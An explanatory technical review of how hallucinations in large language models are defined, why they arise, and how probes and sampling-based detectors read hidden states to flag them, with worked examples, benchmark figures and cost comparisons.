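# Can hallucinations in large language models be detected from internal activations, and what would correcting them require?

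## What a hallucination is, and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers a question by producing one likely word after another. Some of its answers are false or contain invented details, but read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. They also use the term for fluent statements that contradict or go beyond the document the model was working from.

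*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls. A reader who saw only one of those dates would have had no way to tell it from a correct answer. Researchers therefore look for a warning sign in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

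### Two kinds of hallucination

A model's answer can be wrong about the world or wrong about a document, and it can easily be one without the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Suppose a model is given the passage and asked who holds the office today. If it copies the name, its answer is faithful to the passage but false. If it gives the newer name, which it learned in training, its answer is true but the passage doesn't support it. If the question were instead "who holds the office, according to this document?", the copied name would be the right answer.

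The same words can be a hallucination in one task and correct in another. Older taxonomies, which Kalai and colleagues follow, call an output *intrinsic* if it contradicts the user's prompt and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Theorists sometimes use a stricter standard that does not depend on truth. In the framework of *Innovation* (2026), which goes back to 2024 work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. Under this standard, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

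A hallucination detector learns from labelled examples. If the labels mark departures from a supplied document, it learns something different than if they mark falsehoods, so a good score on one kind of label is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

### From prompt to next word

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector, first by mixing in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then by a further calculation on each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer, and usually contains thousands of numbers. There is one hidden state per token per layer, so a 100-token exchange in a 40-layer model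 produces 4,000.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Turkey is" and the model gives 0.70 to "Ankara", 0.25 to "Istanbul" and the remaining 0.05 to all other tokens. The software either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. With random draws, the model would write "Istanbul" one time in four.

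A model's output confidence is the probability it assigned to the words it wrote. Anyone who can see this probability can use it as a crude hallucination detector without looking inside the model, so a method that reads hidden states is worthwhile only if it works better. Reading hidden states also requires access to the running model, which customers of commercial systems generally do not have.

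Splitting text into tokens can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A plausible reason is that the model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

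### Why models hallucinate, and how often

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining they fit it to the statistics of a huge collection of text, and in post-training they adjust it to be a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, argue that each stage contributes a different cause of hallucination.

Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (*V*) and some erroneous (*E*). Make a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Then use the model as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write *m* for the share of test items this classifier gets wrong, and err for the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.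 For any pretrained model,

err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that cut-off, that is, the gap between the share of its own output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it.

The proof starts with 2*m*, which equals the share of errors that the classifier passes plus the share of valid text that it rejects, because half the test is valid and half is erroneous. The model gives each error that passes a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the first share is at most the probability that the model writes one of those errors. The second share is the proportion of real text below the cut-off, which differs by at most δ from the proportion of the model's output below it. Valid statements make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output below the cut-off, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or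 less, and the rest of that output must be errors.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model that has never seen the fact cannot tell the right date from the others. Because the classifier fails, the model must write false birthdays. Spelling is the opposite case because it follows patterns that the training text repeats constantly.

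Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts fall into the birthday category from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the items in a sample have appeared only once, about a fifth of the items that come next are likely to be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. That term is 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 points at a hundred million, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for small collections.

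The bound still allows some systems to avoid errors entirely, such as a model that always answers "I don't know" or a lookup table that declines any question it has no entry for. These systems are badly calibrated as models of text (δ is large), which pretraining discourages. Post-training does not have this constraint and could in principle teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues attribute its frequent failure to do so to how benchmarks are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of scoring, and only one gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

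*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect to gain points by answering only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. The paper supports that claim with this reasoning and a survey of benchmarks, but reports no experiment in which new scoring rules made a model more honest.

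Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measured hallucination in leading models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

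Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, so a rate of 59% does not mean that Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. The same page ranks models by a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones. Two slightly older models on it show that a model can answer more questions correctly and still have a much higher hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at roughly 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate near 69%.

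The rate can also change quickly. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher. Artificial Analysis has since changed the question set, so the 51% can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Probes, and how researchers score them

The simplest tool for reading a hidden state is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states from answers they have already marked as correct or hallucinated. Its formula is

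*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. The output *p* is the probe's estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination.

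In a toy example, the hidden state is *h* = (0.8, −1.5, 2.0), and the probe has *w* = (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) and *b* = −1.0. Multiplying the matching entries of *h* and *w* gives 0.4, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2.4. Adding *b* gives 1.4, and the sigmoid of 1.4 is about 0.80. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of entries, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

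*w* is a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving *h* along *w* changes the score, and moving it at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged. If a linear probe works well, then something correlated with hallucination varies along a straight line inside the model, but we can't tell from the probe alone what it is.

Evaluating a probe, or any other detector, takes more than one number. Suppose a detector scores ten answers, with higher scores meaning more suspect. The four hallucinations get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six correct answers get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Using the detector means choosing a threshold and flagging every answer that scores above it. The hit rate, which papers usually call recall, is the share of hallucinations that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations.

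| Threshold | Answers flagged | Hallucinations among them | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 100% | 57% |

AUROC, the metric that papers report most often, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The hallucination scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

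AUROC does not reflect how rare hallucinations are, which matters a great deal in use. At a given AUROC, rarer hallucinations mean more false alarms for each one caught. If the example above had the same four hallucinations but 96 correct answers, sixteen at each of the six scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, and a threshold of 0.55 would still catch three of the four hallucinations. But the detector would also flag the sixteen correct answers that scored 0.7, so only 3 of its 19 flags would be right, and precision would drop from 75% to 16%.

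Even a perfect detector does not supply the right answer. Huang likewise distinguishes reading a feature out of a model from intervening on it. A hidden state that predicts a truth label is a candidate place to intervene, but whether changing it improves the answer needs a separate test. What a correction requires also depends on the error. The prompt contains the information needed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and a model that spells the word out can get the count right. The name of a current office-holder may be in the weights or may require a newer document. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, changing the hidden states will not produce it, and the best the model can do unaided is decline to answer. We should therefore ask of any method whether it can detect the error from inside the model and, if so, where the right answer would come from.

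## How a detector is trained on hidden states

A linear probe scores a hidden state with a list of weights *w* and a shift *b*. To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect true and false statements, run the model on each, save a hidden state, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built SAPLMA, an early detector, this way in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Later detectors mostly follow the same steps, with different choices at each one.

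### Collecting and labelling statements

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, they turned each row of a table of facts into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one using the value from another row, which gave hydrogen an atomic number of 34. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites, and two people checked them.

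In a paired test, the model reads prepared true and false statements that share their topics and wording. The labels are close to certain. The statements need to match because a classifier will use any difference between the two groups. If all the true statements were about cities and all the false ones about animals, it would learn to tell cities from animals. However, the model only reads these statements, and its hidden states may look different when it makes a mistake of its own.

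In a free-generation test, the model writes its own answers, and researchers need a way to mark them. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, count a trivia answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Other researchers measure how many words the two answers share, or use another model to compare their meanings. These methods make mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, give the example of a question about where the body best absorbs iron. The reference answer is the duodenum, which is the first part of the small intestine. The model answered "in the small intestine", and the automatic marking counted this as a hallucination. A detector trained on such labels partly learns to reproduce the marking method's mistakes.

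Human labelers are more accurate, but they are slow, and some statements are not clearly true or false. Three people used web searches to label 245 sentences written by a model in Azaria and Mitchell's study, and they agreed about 98% of the time. All three marked the claim that Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day as false, though Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter.

Refusals also need a label. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) puts refusals in the same class as hallucinations, because its goal was to find correct answers. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance would need to label refusals separately, or the detector will treat "I don't know" as an error.

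### Choosing a token and a layer

A simple probe reads only one of the model's many hidden states, so researchers have to choose a token and a layer. Reading at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, gives the earliest warning. But the hidden state there is the same whichever answer the model goes on to give. If the model would write "Ankara" 70% of the time and "Istanbul" 25% of the time, the probe gives both answers the same score. It can estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong, but not whether a particular answer is right.

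A probe can be trained on the hidden state at the end of the answer, which depends on the words the model wrote. In a long answer, though, this one hidden state covers many claims, so detectors for long text are usually trained on labels for individual names and dates instead. The signal may also be strongest on the words that state the answer, such as "Istanbul" in a longer sentence, but their position varies between responses, and finding them can take further calls to a language model.

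No fixed token position is best for every model. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) trained separate probes on the first three and last three tokens of each answer, at every layer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first token worked better than the last for Mistral-7B (AUROC 0.80 against 0.77). For Qwen2.5-7B, the last token was much better (0.87 against 0.75).

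A detector's accuracy depends partly on which layer its hidden states come from. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to process low-level features of the text and the last layer to focus on choosing the next token, so they tried five layers from the middle to the end of two 32-layer models. With OPT-6.7b, the 20th layer gave 71% accuracy and the last layer 64%. With Llama 2 7B, the 16th layer gave 83% and the last layer 71%. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests on three Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the best layer was typically 7 to 11 layers from the end.

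Trying six token positions at every layer of a 36-layer model means training 216 probes, and the best of them will score well partly by luck. Researchers therefore choose the position and layer on one set of examples and report the score on another. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses SAPLMA to measure what a model has stored, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set.

### Fitting the classifier

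Suppose each hidden state has only two entries, and we have hidden states from four correct answers and four false ones. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the mean of the correct group from the mean of the false group. The correct group's mean is (2, 2) and the false group's is (4, 3), so *w* = (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1). The score of a hidden state (*x*, *y*) is 2*x* + *y*, and a higher score makes the answer more suspect.

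| Answer | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Correct | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Correct | (2, 3) | 7 |
| Correct | (3, 2) | 8 |
| False | (2, 2) | 6 |
| False | (4, 3) | 11 |
| False | (4, 5) | 13 |
| False | (6, 2) | 14 |

Four false and four correct answers make 16 pairs. The false answers with scores of 11, 13 and 14 outscore all four correct ones, and the one with a score of 6 outscores two. The false answer therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The midpoint between the two means is (3, 2.5), which scores 8.5. If we flag every answer above that score, we catch three of the four false answers and raise no false alarms.

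The false answer at (2, 2) lies at the mean of the four correct ones. Any linear score would give it the average of their scores, so no choice of *w* would let a linear probe on these two numbers rank it above all of them.

Researchers usually fit *w* and *b* by logistic regression, which adjusts them to make the average loss over the training examples small. The loss for each example is −log *p* if the answer is false and −log(1 − *p*) if it is correct, where *p* is the probe's estimated probability of a hallucination. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression accounts for how much each entry varies within the groups. If the second entry varied widely in both groups for some unrelated reason, it would get less weight. The difference of means is still useful for mapping where in a model the signal lies.

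The AUROC of 0.875 overstates the probe's performance, because *w* was computed from the same eight points. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs and a shift can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,097 hidden states, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training examples means very little. The classifier has to be judged on examples it has not seen, taking into account how different they are from the training set. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

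### What SAPLMA found

SAPLMA's classifier is a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, rather than a linear probe. The 71% and 83% accuracies above are averages over the six held-out topics, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, so wording alone explained little of the result. OPT-6.7b also reached 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true.

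The detector's accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that it did better on cities because Llama 2's training data contain much more about them.

They also compared SAPLMA with the probability the model gave to each sentence, which depends heavily on length and on how common the words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" nearly a billion times the probability of a longer true sentence about water. SAPLMA gave the flat-Earth sentence a 3% chance of being true.

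To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels at random and trained the classifier again. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, and they concluded that the classifier could not simply memorise the labels. But its 1.1 million or so weights are enough to memorise some 5,000 labels, so a likelier explanation is that it trained for only five passes over the data. Accuracy on held-out topics is better evidence against overfitting.

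The results were weaker on the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself. The classifier was 60% accurate using the 20th layer, which had worked best on the prepared statements, and 64% accurate using the 28th, the best layer here. It labelled about 70% of the sentences true, though just under half were. After Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, accuracy with the 28th layer rose to 71% on the rest. GPT-4, a better-informed model, reached 84% from the text alone, without access to the hidden states.

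SAPLMA's training sentences were also all affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found the classifier failed to generalize to negated statements. A detector that had learned to recognize truth in general should classify "Paris is not in France" as false.

### A search without labels

Training a detector this way requires knowing which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find a truth direction without that information. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

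They take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻), then save the hidden state for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in which one is true. To remove the difference due to the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. They then fit a linear probe *p* that minimises, averaged over all questions,

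[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term is added, which shrinks as the smaller probability approaches zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. If it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

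Swapping true and false doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one.

Without using labels, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Choosing the answer the model itself found more probable, after correcting for a bias towards one of the answer labels, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the method failed to recover much of the information in the hidden states.

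In a further test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states may still have encoded the right answer when its output was wrong, but the researchers add that correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. When the probe used hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the output, its accuracy fell about as much as the model's.

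The main objection to the method is that any feature that takes opposite values on the "Yes" and "No" versions of a text gives a low loss, whether or not it represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method assumes the most prominent feature left after removing the last-word difference is the model's knowledge, which may not be the case.

### Measuring disagreement between samples

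Another way to do without truth labels is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and that disagreement was itself a warning. Semantic entropy, a measure by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, puts a number on it. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it in three steps:

1. Draw *N* answers to the question at random, usually ten.
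2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other. "Ankara" and "It's Ankara" therefore count as the same answer.
3. Take the share of answers in each group, *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*N*, and compute the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose seven of ten answers mean Ankara, two Istanbul and one Izmir. Then *H* = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. For ten answers, *H* ranges from 0 when all agree to ln 10, or 2.30, when all differ.

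Generating ten extra answers takes a lot of computation, so Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the entropy from a single answer. For each training question, they computed the entropy from ten samples and labelled it high or low, so nobody had to mark answers as right or wrong. They chose the cut-off that minimised the variation within each group. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of the model's most likely answer.

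The probe separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and it was only slightly worse when it read the end of the prompt. One dataset, BioASQ, was too easy because it has many yes-no questions. These leave little room for disagreement, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question.

A better check was to give Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78%, and the measured entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

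Probes trained on uncertainty detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets, the uncertainty probes' AUROC was 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model and answer length, but still lower than that of methods that draw ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty should be easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts.

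The evidence that semantic entropy probes transfer better than ordinary correctness probes is mixed. Suresh and colleagues ran twenty transfers between question sets. Their own detector's AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes, but at most 6% higher than that of ordinary correctness probes on the last layer, so the ordinary probes transferred better in those tests.

INSIDE, the method of Chen and colleagues, also draws ten answers, but compares their hidden states instead of their wording. It takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer and computes Σ, the 10 × 10 matrix of covariances between them. The score, called EigenScore, is

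(1/*K*) log det(Σ + α*I*),

where *K* is the number of answers, *I* is the identity matrix and α is 0.001, which keeps the determinant above zero. This equals the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues. If the ten hidden states are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero, so the score is low. If they point in many directions, several eigenvalues are sizeable and the score is high.

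With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. A measure of word overlap between the answers reached 0.75, and output confidence reached 0.64. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, output confidence did slightly better than EigenScore (0.84 against 0.83).

Chen and colleagues' own examples also show that the method can miss a wrong answer when the model repeats it. Asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model repeated "the Detroit Red Wings" in its samples, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.23 and the other nine were 0.001, so the score, which is the mean of their base-10 logarithms, was (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. A question the model answered correctly every time also scored −2.63.

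Any method that relies on disagreement, including semantic entropy, has this blind spot. Chen and colleagues try to reduce it by cutting off extreme values in the hidden states, which they associate with overconfident answers. This raised the AUROC by at most 1.8 points.

### Reading many layers and tokens

Because the best position varies between models, several groups have built detectors that use many positions and learn which ones matter. Suresh and colleagues' detector, CLAP, takes the hidden states of the answer's last token at every layer, reduces each to 128 numbers, and treats the layers as a sequence, as a language model treats words. One or two attention layers combine them, and a linear classifier predicts whether the answer is hallucinated.

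CLAP's average AUROC over three question sets was higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer for all five models, but only by 0.001 to 0.025. The choice of training examples made a much larger difference. With LLaMA-7B, a linear probe trained only on each question's most likely answer had an AUROC of 0.76 on randomly sampled answers. Adding sampled answers to the training set raised it to 0.89, and CLAP trained on the same data got 0.90.

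*Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) trains its detector on selected parts of the hidden states rather than all of them. It trains linear probes at the first and last generation steps and keeps the layers where the probes work best. From those layers it takes the entries with the largest probe weights, joins them into one vector and feeds that to a small neural network.

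ACT-ViT, from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, uses the hidden states from every layer at every token of the answer. It arranges them in a grid of layers by tokens and treats the grid like an image in which each pixel holds thousands of numbers instead of three colour values. It shrinks the grid to 8 by 100 cells by keeping the largest values in each region. A linear map specific to each language model then converts the hidden states to a common size, and a transformer of the type used for images classifies the result. Because only the linear map is specific to one model, the rest of the detector can be trained on hidden states from several models at once.

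ACT-ViT had a higher AUROC than the best single-position probe on 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 0.91 on TriviaQA, against 0.87 for the probe. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues left the combination they tested on out of the training data, ACT-ViT still beat output confidence in 13 of 15 cases. This is a fairly mild test, because the training data still included the other two models' answers to the same dataset.

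### Learnable prompt embeddings

The detectors above read different parts of the language model's computation without changing it. Mrykhin and Malykh's prompt embedding probes (PEP) change the computation so that a simple probe works better. PEP inserts a few extra vectors, typically about five, among those that represent the text's tokens. These extra vectors don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts them together with the weights of a linear probe, while the model's own weights stay fixed. When inserted at the start of the text, the vectors influence every later hidden state. With five vectors and hidden states of 4,096 entries, the vectors and probe together have 24,577 numbers to train.

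PEP beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of Qwen3 models and datasets. The exception was the smallest model on medical exam questions, where both methods were close to guessing. On TriviaQA, PEP raised the score from 0.766 to 0.793 for the smallest model and from 0.755 to 0.868 for the largest, and the gain grew with model size. Even when PEP read the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, and the ordinary probe read the end of the answer, PEP did better in eight of nine cases.

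Mrykhin and Malykh also had one model process answers that another had generated. The largest model was usually the best detector, whichever model had generated the answer. Some of the signal such a probe uses may therefore come from how a capable model processes the text, rather than from how the answer was generated.

PEP transfers poorly between datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh used three datasets, covering trivia, school mathematics and medicine. With Gemma 3 12B, they trained detectors on two of the datasets and tested them on the third.

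| Test dataset | Linear probe AUROC | PEP AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are barely better than guessing. CLAP, trained on TriviaQA with LLaMA-7B, also dropped from 0.82 on new trivia questions to 0.57 on questions about which country a city is in. A high score on the kind of question a detector was trained on is weak evidence of how well it will do on other kinds.

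### The cost at run time

A detector that reads hidden states the model has already computed adds almost no computation to generating an answer. A 7-billion-weight model does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so even CLAP's 40 million are well under 1% of the computation for one token. Detection methods add substantial computation when they run the model again.

| Detector | Truth labels for training | Extra work per answer |
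|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | One multiplication per entry, about 4,000 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | About 1.1 million multiplications |
| Contrast-consistent search | No, except to tell "true" from "false" | The model reads a "Yes" and a "No" version |
| Semantic entropy | No | About ten more answers, plus a second model to compare them |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | Same as a linear probe |
| INSIDE | No | About ten more answers, plus 0.06 seconds for the score |
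| CLAP | Yes | About 40 million operations |
| ACT-ViT | Yes | About 0.00001 seconds, plus memory for the hidden states |
| PEP | Yes | The model reads the question and answer again |

ACT-ViT first shrinks the full grid of hidden states because it takes a lot of memory, about 0.2 gigabytes for a 50-layer model and a 512-token answer. PEP needs another pass because its vectors would change the answer if they were present while the model wrote it. PEP also trains more slowly than an ordinary probe because every training step runs the whole language model, whereas researchers training ordinary probes can run the model over the examples once, save the hidden states, and fit as many probes as they like. Training PEP on one GPU took about 85 minutes for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-weight model on mathematics problems.

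## Finding fabricated details in long answers as they are written

A long answer usually mixes true and false details. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a language model's biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin. The model correctly listed a Japan Foundation prize in 2009, but it falsely described him as a professor at the University of California, Davis, and a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A single score for the whole biography could only show that it contains an error, which is likely to be true of any answer with dozens of details. To be useful, a detector has to identify which words are wrong.

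Some tools already find fabricated details by splitting an answer into separate claims, searching for evidence on each one and judging it. Han and colleagues put the cost of one such tool at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for search queries. These tools are also too slow to run while the model is writing. A probe costs almost nothing by comparison, but training one requires answers in which the false words are labeled.

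### Labelling names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. The probes target fabricated entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations) rather than false claims. A name or date occupies particular tokens, so its label can be applied directly to their hidden states. Checking a claim means waiting for the end of the sentence, and the checking program then usually rewrites the claim to make sense alone, so it no longer lines up with the model's tokens.

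To get answers full of such details, the researchers started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions. These often drew vague answers, so they built LongFact++, a set ten times larger. Most of its prompts cover 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The rest ask for biographies (500), answers with references (about 1,000) and the background of landmark US court cases (500). The models refused too often when asked about less famous cases, and refusals contain little to learn from. Each prompt also asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which probably makes models hallucinate more than in ordinary use.

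Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model with access to web search, then copied out the entities in each answer word for word, looked them up, and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinations. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event was an error. The labeller sometimes hallucinated too, commenting on text that was not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any entity that did not match the answer exactly.

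To check Claude's labels, the researchers had one person look up 50 entities without seeing the labels, and that person agreed with 84% of them. They also had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversational answers and plant 904 errors in 100 of them. The labeller found 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. When the larger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the probes' measured AUROC rose by only about 0.01.

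These error rates produce many wrong labels when most entities are correct. Suppose a batch of answers contains 100 fabricated entities and 300 correct ones. At the measured rates, the labeller would flag about 81 of the fabricated entities and 47 of the correct ones, so more than a third of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues add that errors planted in Wikipedia text are probably easier to verify than models' own errors.

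### Training on spans

The labels cover whole phrases, but often only one token is wrong. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may be only in the last token, "02". The ordinary logistic loss treats every token in the phrase as hallucinated, so it penalises the probe for giving "born" a low score. If the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.1 for each of the first three and −ln 0.9 for the last, or 7.0 in total, even though only the incorrect token got a high score.

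Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term that depends only on the highest score in each phrase, or span:

*L* = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ over the tokens *i* in span *s*).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for token *i*, and *y* is the label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. In the example, the second term is only −ln 0.9, about 0.1. For a correct entity, this term is small only if every token in the span scores low.

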